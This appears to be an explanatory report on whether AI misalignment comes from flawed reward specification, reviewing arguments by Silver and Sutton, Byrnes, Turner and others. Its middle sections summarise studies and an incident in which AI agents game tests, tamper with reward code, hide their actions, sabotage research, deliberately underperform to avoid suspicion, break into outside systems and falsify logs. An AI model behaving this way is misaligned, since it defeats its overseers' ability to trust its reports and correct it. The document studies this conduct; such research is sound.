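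They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measured effects in the world, such as resting heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People can also provide grounded rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who reads the recipe can only predict whether it will be.

No single measurement would make an agent do whatever its user wanted, so Silver and Sutton let the user steer the choice of measurements:

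1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network combines measured signals, for instance heart rate, sleep and steps taken, into one number, which becomes the reward.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses the report to adjust the network, so that different signals count or the same signals count differently.
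5. The agent goes on learning under the adjusted reward.

This makes two optimization problems, one inside the other. The lower level finds the policy that earns the most reward given w, the network's adjustable settings. The upper level looks for the w whose policy earns the best feedback from the user. Since the agent does most of its learning at the lower level, a small amount of human feedback can direct much of that learning.

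The ambulance service could apply this by measuring the share of recorded urgent calls that it reaches on time and the share of recorded patients who survive. The reward is w times the on-time share plus (1 − w) times the survival share.

| Option | On-time share | Survival share | Units of good (true objective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest dispatch | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Relabel hard calls | 0.95 | 0.75 | 4 |
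| Leave hard calls off the record | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 |

Suppose at first that the program has found only two options, honest dispatch and relabelling. With w = 1, only the on-time share counts, so the program relabels. Families complain, and the upper level lowers w to 0.4. Honest dispatch now earns 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.86 and relabelling earns 0.83, so the program goes back to honest dispatch and the complaints stop. Nobody had to write down a correct reward at the start, and any w below one half would have worked.

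Silver and Sutton count being able to change an agent's reward as a safety benefit. In the standard example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before production uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They acknowledge that, as with goals between people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

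They describe the method in only a few paragraphs. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post of August 2026, points out that they don't explain which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how the agent should use later evidence to revise what it learned earlier.

### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would fail for reasons that no simple patch could fix. Byrnes works on aligning the kind of reinforcement-learning agents they have in mind, and he agrees with them that such agents are coming.

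He begins with the measured signals. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on Spanish exam results, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. A powerful enough agent could force its user to exercise forever. User feedback is also a signal, and an agent can raise it by pressuring people into giving good reports. The dispatcher could raise it without threats, by sending its satisfaction survey only to patients whom an ambulance reached quickly.

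Silver and Sutton could answer that in their design the user's feedback chooses the reward and isn't itself the reward. Byrnes replies that choosing among rewards doesn't help if every available reward leads to dangerous behaviour. In the last row of the table, for example, once the program learns to leave hard calls off the record, it earns 0.95 from doing so whatever w is, while honest dispatch never earns more than 0.90. Families still complain, but the upper level has no setting that would satisfy them. The service has to measure something new, such as the number of calls that come in.

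Byrnes asserts without proof that every reward in such a set would be bad. In the two-option version of the example, half the possible settings were good. The outcome depends on what the agent can do, and Byrnes assumes it can do a great deal.

Silver and Sutton also say in a footnote that the user's feedback may be treated as a single overall reward, which the agent pursues through the measured signals. This gives the agent a direct reason to manipulate the feedback. Keeping the levels separate weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, because an agent that plans far ahead may still gain by preventing a complaint that would change its future rewards.

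Byrnes's other objection is that the agent may learn a goal that differs from its reward. Agents of this kind judge a plan by a learned estimate of how much reward it will bring, called a value function. Training pulls the estimate towards the actual reward, but the two can diverge in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug that would feel very good, and who may take medication that blocks its effect. The refusal is sensible for the person, but a programmer who relied on reward to control an agent would be alarmed if the agent avoided reward in the same way. Correcting the reward changes behaviour only after the agent has received the new reward and learned from it, which may be too late if the agent's plan is to copy itself to another computer.

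Both objections concern future agents that learn almost everything from reward. Byrnes exempts the language models of early 2025, which learned most of their behaviour from human writing, and he treats their apparent kindness as some evidence that they really were kind. Neither side reports an experiment. Silver and Sutton sketch a design, and Byrnes answers with hypothetical cases.

### Answers to Byrnes

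Silver addressed the problem of gaming in a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and choose a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained. Byrnes responds by asking what code would give a system that overall goal.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on the social network X. Elsewhere he tends to question whether people should try to control AI's goals at all. When Patel suggests giving AI systems robust, prosocial values, as parents do with children, Sutton asks whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, and says that change should be voluntary. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". Rifat reports in *What is the future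 of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a 2023 event that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. These remarks bear on who should choose a machine's objective, but they don't explain how a user's feedback could resist manipulation once the user has chosen one.

A commenter on Byrnes's post offers a better answer. Gaming makes systems less useful as well as less safe, for example when they write papers that look good but are wrong. Developers might therefore have to solve the problem before they could build very capable agents, which would give them a commercial reason to solve it even if they weren't cautious.

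Byrnes responds by imagining an owner who tells an AI to earn a billion dollars and holds a button that delivers its reward. The owner checks the bank account and presses the button only when sure that the money is real. Until the agent could seize the button, this would produce a capable and profitable agent, even though nobody had solved specification gaming in general.

His response seems right about profit. Feedback can correct a reward only if the person giving it can tell that something has gone wrong, and the owner can tell by checking a bank balance. Byrnes thinks the same method would fail for AI safety research, because experts in that field disagree persistently and so some of them must find wrong arguments convincing. An agent rewarded for convincing them would learn to do that, whether or not its arguments were right.

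### Whether endless correction makes a failure incidental

Developers already correct rewards by hand. In the video game *Coast Runners*, a boat that received points for hitting targets drove in circles, on fire, instead of finishing the race. Byrnes says the usual remedy is to turn the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and train it again. He accepts that this works well today. Silver and Sutton would in effect automate these corrections and continue them for as long as the agent runs.

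A reward that needs correcting forever has a structural flaw, even if each correction is quick and easy, because no single correction removes the flaw. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether the errors shrink. If the first error destroys 4 units of good and each later one destroys half as much as the one before, the total loss stays below 8 however many errors there are, but if every error destroys 4 units, the total grows without limit. A single error could also end the corrections by leaving people unable to make the next one. Silver and Sutton say that trial and error can "often" correct a reward, but they give no argument that the errors shrink or that a disastrous one won't come early.

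Some researchers think better design could remove the causes of misalignment one by one. Everitt and Hutter respond to the claim that reinforcement learning is inherently unsafe by classifying the sources of misalignment and describing a way to remove each type. Byrnes himself thinks a good reward function probably exists, because he regards human brains as reinforcement learners and some very capable people are also kind.

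In a later post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes blames a large class of rewards that depend only on outward behaviour or the state of the world. Every signal in Silver and Sutton's fitness example belongs to this class. If such a reward penalizes lying, it can penalize only the lies that somebody detects, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught. Improving the detector doesn't solve this, because better lies can still evade it. He thinks human social instincts respond partly to what a person is thinking, which is why people can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody discovers.

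If Byrnes is right, the failure is structural for this class of rewards but not for reinforcement learning as a whole, because a different kind of reward could prevent it without any change to the procedure. The view that the objective is at fault would then be largely correct. But Byrnes does not have such a reward, and he says nobody yet knows how the relevant part of the brain's own reward function works.

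## The view that trained agents do not pursue their reward, and the experiments on it

Russell's argument and the reply that only the objective is at fault both assume that a machine pursues the objective it receives. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects that assumption for neural networks that learn from reward. He argues that reward changes what a network tends to do, but that the network need not pursue reward and will probably pursue something else. If he is right, a theorem about reward-maximizing agents applies to a trained network only when training has produced such an agent.

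### How reward changes a network

Turner illustrates this with someone who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the person's brain, and a process called credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might be that seeing friends will be fun and that the pizza shop is nearby. They are not about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make the person care about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetition could produce someone who seeks reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default.

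His essay is about policy-gradient training, a family of methods that developers commonly use on language models. These methods adjust the probability of each action directly. In the simplest of them, called REINFORCE, each adjustable number θ in the network changes after an action a by

θ ← θ + α × r × (slope of log π(a) with respect to θ)

where r and α are the reward and the learning rate, as in Q-learning, and π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action.

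Suppose the ambulance dispatcher learns this way. It relabels hard calls with probability p and dispatches honestly otherwise, and a single number θ sets p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When it relabels, it scores 0.95 and θ rises by α × 0.95 × (1 − p). When it dispatches honestly, it scores 0.80 and θ falls by α × 0.80 × p. The average change per shift is therefore

α × 0.15 × p(1 − p)

The score affects only how far θ moves. The program does not need to represent the score, and after training it can keep relabelling calls without receiving another score. The change in θ also depends on how often the program already relabels calls. It is about 250 times smaller when p is one in a thousand than when p is one half, and it is zero if the program never relabels.

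But the average change always favours relabelling, because relabelling scores higher. A program that tries relabelling often enough will learn to game its score without caring about it, so Turner's argument offers no protection against specification gaming.

He argues against a different prediction, that training will produce a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such a dispatcher would rather get a perfect score with every ambulance parked than send every ambulance promptly with the scoring switched off. The program in the example has only learned to relabel calls, and its training doesn't determine which of the two it would choose.

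Turner also denies that a reward function is a kind of utility function. Designers often reward progress towards a goal, a practice called reward shaping, without thinking that the progress is valuable in itself. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize and ask instead what dispositions a given reward will produce. Silver and Sutton's two-level design partly fits this advice, since its upper level evaluates a reward by the behaviour that results.

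### Agents that do maximize reward

Some learning methods are proven to reach the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, stores a value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. Turner imagines a drug on the other side of the world that carries an enormous reward. Value iteration would eventually pass the drug's value back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get it. These proofs assume that the method covers every state. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks the proofs don't apply to general agents in the real world. The Q-learning dispatcher found the higher-scoring option because it had only two to try.

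AIXI, a mathematical agent that Hutter defined, is a harder case for Turner. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and take permanent control of its reward, unless the reward were something like a constant. He denies that this matters in practice, because AIXI maximizes reward by definition and, as far as he knows, no real training method approaches AIXI as the method improves.

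In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the learner doesn't predict the consequences of its actions. This leaves open whether agents that plan pursue their reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

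### The reply that training selects for high scores

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Turner's essay that he expects training to select for reward-seeking over time. His reasoning is that training keeps whatever changes raise the score, and if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to do the task.

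Turner had anticipated the argument and thinks it would also imply that humans mostly pursue reproductive success, since evolution selected for it, when in fact they mostly pursue other things. He adds that training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that seek red objects.

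This second point holds only while reward and the things that accompany it keep occurring together. Christiano objected that an agent would learn to care about the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings. It can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the raters will score highest, so training keeps pushing it to do that. The dispatcher's score differs from the good it does in the same way.

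Byrnes defended a version of Turner's position. In an agent's first few successes, reward and task completion may go together, and the agent may come to care about the task. If it then becomes capable enough to understand its own training, it can avoid situations that would teach it to care about something else. Turner thinks such an agent would leave a reward button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would gradually replace its concern for the task. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the reward, and would pursue it unless something weighed against doing so. Turner pointed out that people learned to avoid vices long before they knew that brains have reward circuits.

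The arguments support different predictions depending on how often the reward is wrong. If it is nearly always accurate, with one rare and drastic exception such as seizing the button, an agent might learn the task first and never try the exception. If it is slightly wrong all the time, every training step favours attention to the scorer, and the agent can't avoid the error. Rewards based on human ratings are probably closer to the second case.

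An agent that doesn't care about reward might still interfere with it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values. Tampering could therefore protect some other goal, so observing it wouldn't establish that the agent values reward.

### A wrong goal from a correct reward

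Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and others. An agent in a video game received a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

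The designers wanted the agent to collect the coin, and they correctly rewarded it for doing so. But during training, every run to the right also ended at the coin, so collecting the coin and running right earned identical rewards, and the training updates couldn't favor one goal over the other. If someone moves the coin, the agent still runs right.

Missing the coin is bad by both the proxy objective and the true one, so the agent's failure to get it is not a specification failure. This counts against the view that only the objective is at fault, since no improvement to the reward would have helped while the coin stayed in the same place during training. The result supports Turner's claim that a network can learn something that accompanied reward in training instead of reward itself. The usual remedy is to vary the training, in this case by moving the coin so that running right no longer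 reliably earns reward. But someone has to notice which features always occur together, and a rich environment contains many more of them than a simple game.

### Gaming the task and wanting the reward

Since 2022, language models have become known for tricks such as hardcoding the answers to a test, and people have asked Turner whether this proves him wrong. He answers that the term "reward hacking" covers two things, specification gaming and reward optimization. A system that optimizes reward tries to raise it for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function or searching for whatever input its particular scorer rates highest. He thinks nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, and he did not deny in his essay that this happens.

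He also warns against inferring a model's motives from what it writes. A model that reasons "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. The model would contradict his claim only if it valued reward in itself.

Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had expected a network to acquire other aims before it had any concept of reward, as children love their friends long before they learn about the brain. But language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, including text about reward and reinforcement learning, so they already have the concept when reward training starts, and that training can strengthen thoughts that involve it. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may also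 imitate the reward-seeking AI systems described in their training text.

He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. A published result would prove him wrong if it described a system that met three conditions:

1. Offered a clear choice, it picks more reward without the task over the task without more reward, in over 70 percent of cases and across varied tasks.
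2. It acquired this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself and doesn't merely find unintended ways to complete tasks.

His second prediction is about the cause of the behaviour. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour doesn't come from imitating stories about AI, for example by reproducing it in a model whose training data didn't mention AI.

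These conditions are demanding, especially the third, and a system could do a great deal of harm without meeting them, for example by gaming every task without valuing reward. Whether a model values reward matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging how dangerous it is. If it values reward itself, developers need above all to protect the scoring process, but if it has learned particular tricks, they need to know which tricks and when it uses them.

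### How often trained models game their tasks

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, from the work of more than 100 researchers, in which AI systems found solutions nobody expected. In one, an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations that made it look successful. Many of the cases are specification gaming, which supports the view that people leave gaps in the objectives they write. Because the collection consists of surprising cases, it can't establish how common such gaps are. It also includes useful surprises, such as a move in the board game Go that changed how people play.

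The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), by Wang, Tian and colleagues, argues that misspecified values are a structural failure. Human aims have many dimensions, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but a reward is one number, so a scorer gives the same number to very different outputs. For instance, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to a sound proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the right answer. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce, and a scorer that adapts alongside the model may come to share the model's blind spots.

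Wang and colleagues call the result "inevitable", which is stronger than their argument supports. Giving different outputs equal scores does no harm if people value those outputs equally, as with two ways of winning a chess game. The result also depends on gaming being easier for the model than doing the work. Still, their account explains why repairs tend to be partial, because a better scorer distinguishes some of the outputs that the old one scored equally, but not all of them.

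*CheatBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, abandoned part of a training run and went back to an earlier version. The agents had learned to fill their answers with disclaimers, because a reward meant to improve honesty favoured them, and to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. The disclaimers are plain specification gaming. They fit well with the view that the objective is at fault and with the warning that repairing one reward can create the next problem. Addressing unmentioned reviewers is more ambiguous, because it suggests that the agents had learned something about who was scoring them.

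*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists how often gaming occurred under different instructions in tests that the evaluation organization METR reported in 2025. The rate was 80 percent with the original instructions, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Small differences between these rates may be chance, but their general level suggests that unclear instructions do not fully explain the gaming. It also supports Russell's reply to Brooks and Mitchell that a machine can have a clear statement of what people want and still do something else.

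Newer models did much better on a related test. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), Zhang gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repairs, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The only way to pass was to edit the test, which the instructions forbade. No model working alone edited the test in about 150 runs where nobody claimed to authorize it. In another 52 runs, a message falsely claimed that a person had approved the edit. Sol then edited the test twice and Gemini once, and Gemini undid its edit on the next turn.

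Zhang's result suggests that developers can reduce a known kind of gaming, as one would expect if many of these failures were incidental. It doesn't establish that gaming in general has declined, because the study used only seven tasks, some combinations of model and condition had as few as two runs, and the instructions explicitly named the forbidden shortcut. Zhang also recorded whether each model noticed the contradiction, whether it considered the forbidden edit and how it ended the task, but cautions that a model's visible reasoning can't establish its hidden goals.

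### Tampering with the reward

The best-known experiment on reward tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks with escalating opportunities to game the score, then tested whether it would alter the code that computed its reward. Anthropic describes the study as a controlled investigation of how specification gaming can, in principle, develop into more worrying behaviour.

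*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) gives the result as 45 cases of tampering in 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these cases, the model also tried to hide what it had done. Turner cites 8 cases in 33,000, which is close to those seven, but he doesn't explain why his figure differs from the total.

This is tampering in the strict sense. Turner takes its rarity as support for his view, since the model could easily have changed a badly flawed reward and almost never did. His critics can reply that the model did sometimes tamper, and that gaming one kind of task made it more willing to interfere with its reward in another. Both readings have to take into account that Denison and colleagues designed the curriculum to encourage the behaviour and used a model that is now old. The experiment also does not show why the model tampered in those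 45 trials.

### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it hints about how to cheat, and trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, pretend to share its developers' values, and sabotage research. Ozer and colleagues put the rate of attempted sabotage at 12 percent in one test involving safety research.

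Training rewarded the model for cheating on code but not for its other bad behaviour. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". It is hard to explain if the model simply pursued its reward, because sabotaging research in a separate test earned no reward.

In a more informative variation on the experiment, the training presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour disappeared. The two models were rewarded for the same conduct but developed different dispositions, which is strong evidence for Turner's view that a reward function doesn't by itself determine a trained network's goals. Developers can also use this method to reduce misbehaviour without changing the reward, though Højmark and colleagues caution that the remedy is partial and that models trained this way can still generalize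 badly.

Other groups have found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study outside a company's own training system and reported some emergent misalignment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned many ways to cheat and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar tasks, but it did not develop highly dangerous tendencies. The post describes the outcome as a toolkit of strategies with a mild inclination to use them. This is specification gaming with little sign of a wider goal, much as Turner would expect. How far gaming spreads therefore seems to depend on details of training that researchers have not yet identified.

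The scorer can go wrong in a similar way. Developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from human choices to score answers, and then use it as the proxy objective. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) trained reward models and ordinary language models on the same 1,000 pairs of answers to test whether emergent misalignment occurs in both. The reward model's preferences shifted far more than any language model's, although the two kinds of model required different measures. If this result holds, a small amount of bad data could turn a learned proxy objective against people's wishes across a wide range of questions. The fault would be in the objective itself, so training a network on it could teach the wrong behavior whether or not the network pursued reward.

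### Whether models act on what the grader rewards

A model that cares about the task and a model that cares about its score behave identically as long as the scorer rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs:

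1. They make two copies of the same model.
2. They train one copy on invented documents which state that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They train the other copy on documents that state the reverse.
4. They give both copies a task that can be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and count how often each breaks it.

If the model ignores the grader, the copies should not tend to favor what each believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would be simpler, but a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognize that it is being tested.

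The researchers applied the method to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
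| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the later version already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time. The documents about completion therefore changed its behaviour little, while those about honesty changed it almost completely. Højmark and colleagues think both sets of documents also made honesty more salient, which would explain why the earlier version broke fewer promises than before, whichever belief it held.

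The model showed a similar trend in coding style. The invented documents might state, for example, that users prefer one way of writing a loop and the grader another. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

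This is the best evidence in favour of Christiano's prediction. Reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it believed the scorer wanted, though nobody had set out to train that. Turner expected reward-related motives to be secondary, but in this setting the later version of o3 seems to have given them a lot of weight.

The result still does not meet his test for a reward optimizer. In the promise experiment, the copy that believes the grader rewards completion breaks its promise to finish the task, so the same choice serves both the task and the reward. The model also doesn't try to alter the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that wants approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations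 close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

Individual transcripts come closer to showing a preference for reward apart from the task. In one, the user asked for an odd number, the model could see that its grader rewarded even ones, and it gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues selected this example and don't present it as typical. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model obtained answers it wasn't permitted to see, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. A simple desire for the highest immediate score doesn't explain this, though a longer-term concern with its scores might.

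Reward-seeking may be hard to train away, for a reason that makes it structural in this report's sense. An agent that has only learned to run right loses reward when the coin is moved, so further training corrects it. A model that tracks the grader adapts when the grading changes and keeps scoring well, so further training has nothing to penalize. A hidden flaw in the grader then becomes a flaw in the model's behaviour, and where there is no grader, the model's behaviour may have little connection to what developers intended. Much of this is still argument rather than experimental evidence. The measured trend comes from one training run, and versions of o3 without safety training may differ greatly from the models that people use.

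Researchers have also deliberately trained models to seek reward. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), and Zhang reports that these agents sometimes broke rules to succeed in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Ozer and colleagues, the study found large differences between ordinary and deliberately misaligned models, but no general drive for self-preservation and no pursuit of reward beyond the current episode. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that exploits the known biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. Both studies show that a network can have such goals, which Turner accepts, but they do not test his prediction because the researchers trained for the behaviour they then observed.

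### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the tasks. METR called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produces those motives.

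Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 took part in the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, in METR's reconstruction, the motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

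The agents' early cheating was specification gaming. Their later work on the scorer and the logs was at least attempted tampering with the process that judged them. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were also reward-seekers as Højmark and colleagues define the term, because their beliefs about the scorer guided what they did. It is much less clear whether they valued the score in itself, since an agent whose only goal was to finish its assigned task would also have had a reason to study the scorer once honest methods had failed.

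Another weakness in the evidence about motive is that some agents falsified records of their own actions. Published accounts disagree about the scale. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were false, while Ozer and colleagues give the same percentage for successful attempts at concealment. Either way, investigators had to infer the agents' motives partly from records the agents could alter.

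## The view that expected utility and scalar reward are the wrong form for values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that utility functions and scalar (single-number) rewards can't fully represent what people value, however carefully someone chooses the numbers. If they are right, misspecification is structural for reward learners and formal decision procedures, because both work from values expressed in this form. Russell, Sutton and Turner disagree about why machines game their objectives, but none of them blames writing the objective as a single number.

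"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" opposes four assumptions it calls "preferentist": people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximize expected utility, a machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and a machine that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences. It argues that most alignment methods rely on at least two of these.

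### What a preference leaves out

Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better, yet deny that the two are equally good. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. A utility function cannot represent one, because it must score staying as better than leaving, worse, or equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences had such gaps. They worry that a machine using a utility function would steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had made up their minds.

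They also object that a preference only ranks one option above another and doesn't include the reason. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits this behaviour gives apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a value of one to exactly this sequence of purchases and zero to every other. The two predict very different behaviour on the next shopping trip, and the purchases alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

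Programs that infer preferences from behaviour usually allow for human error with a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice) is proportional to e^(β × EU(choice))

When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person nearly always picks the best option. If β is 1 and two options differ by one unit of utility, the person picks the better one about 73 percent of the time. But people also make systematic errors. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment overpriced risky bets, apparently for a consistent psychological reason, and a program using this formula could mistake their error for a taste for risk.

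In place of the formula, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a human decision in three steps:

1. Evaluate: the person judges each option separately by values such as freedom, security or honesty.
2. Commensurate: the person weighs those judgments against each other where the situation allows it, and leaves some options unranked where it doesn't.
3. Decide: the person acts on the resulting, possibly incomplete, ranking.

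This describes people. For machines, they propose that a system should meet the standards of its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help set those standards. A good assistant, for example, admits that it is unsure what the user wants, helps with a hard choice without pushing either option, and may refuse to harm other people. Under this approach, the ambulance dispatcher would be judged by the norms of emergency dispatch, which presumably include keeping honest records, and not by anyone's preferences about response times.

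Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar reward for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check maths homework, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single number can represent their preferences well enough for a system that works only on that task. The charge of structural failure, like Russell's, therefore applies mainly to systems that act across many parts of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe their paper as a broad review that doesn't aim to argue decisively for any one claim.

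### An impossibility theorem about populations

A more exact argument comes from Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He applies results from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems in this field, and the simplest one Eckersley presents uses four conditions:

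- Quality: there is some population of equally well-off people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: if everyone becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living join them, the outcome isn't worse.
- Inequality aversion: if enough badly-off people live alongside a well-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to share a single level of welfare between the two, even one close to the bottom.
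- Egalitarian dominance: of two populations of the same size, one in which everyone is equal, and better off than anyone in the other, is better.

Most people would accept each of these on its own. To see how they conflict, let 100 stand for an excellent life and 1, 2 and 3 for lives barely worth living, and let the population that the quality condition requires be a million people at 100.

| World | Who lives there |
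|---|---|
| P | A million people at 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, and a vast crowd at 1 |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as in Q, all at 3 |

Q is at least as good as P by dominance addition. If the crowd is large enough, R is at least as good as Q by inequality aversion. S is better than R by egalitarian dominance. S is therefore better than P. But the quality condition makes P at least as good as S, so no consistent ranking satisfies all four conditions.

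An objective function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must violate at least one condition outright. Eckersley argues that learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because the result is still a complete ranking, and people who answer one comparison at a time will reproduce the conflict in their answers. Setting an exchange rate between competing goals also works badly. A weighting of total and average well-being that looks sensible for today's population might give the average almost no influence if a change in technology allowed a much larger population.

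Some philosophers give up a condition instead. Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the conclusion that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a high-stakes system while people disagree about it so much. He means systems that exist or soon could, such as software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and so trades some patients' length of life against others' quality of life.

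He proposes objectives that express uncertainty. One version is a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than another, equal to it, or incomparable with it. He proves that in a cycle like the one above, a partial order must leave at least two of the compared pairs incomparable. If only P and S were incomparable, the other three comparisons would still put S above P.

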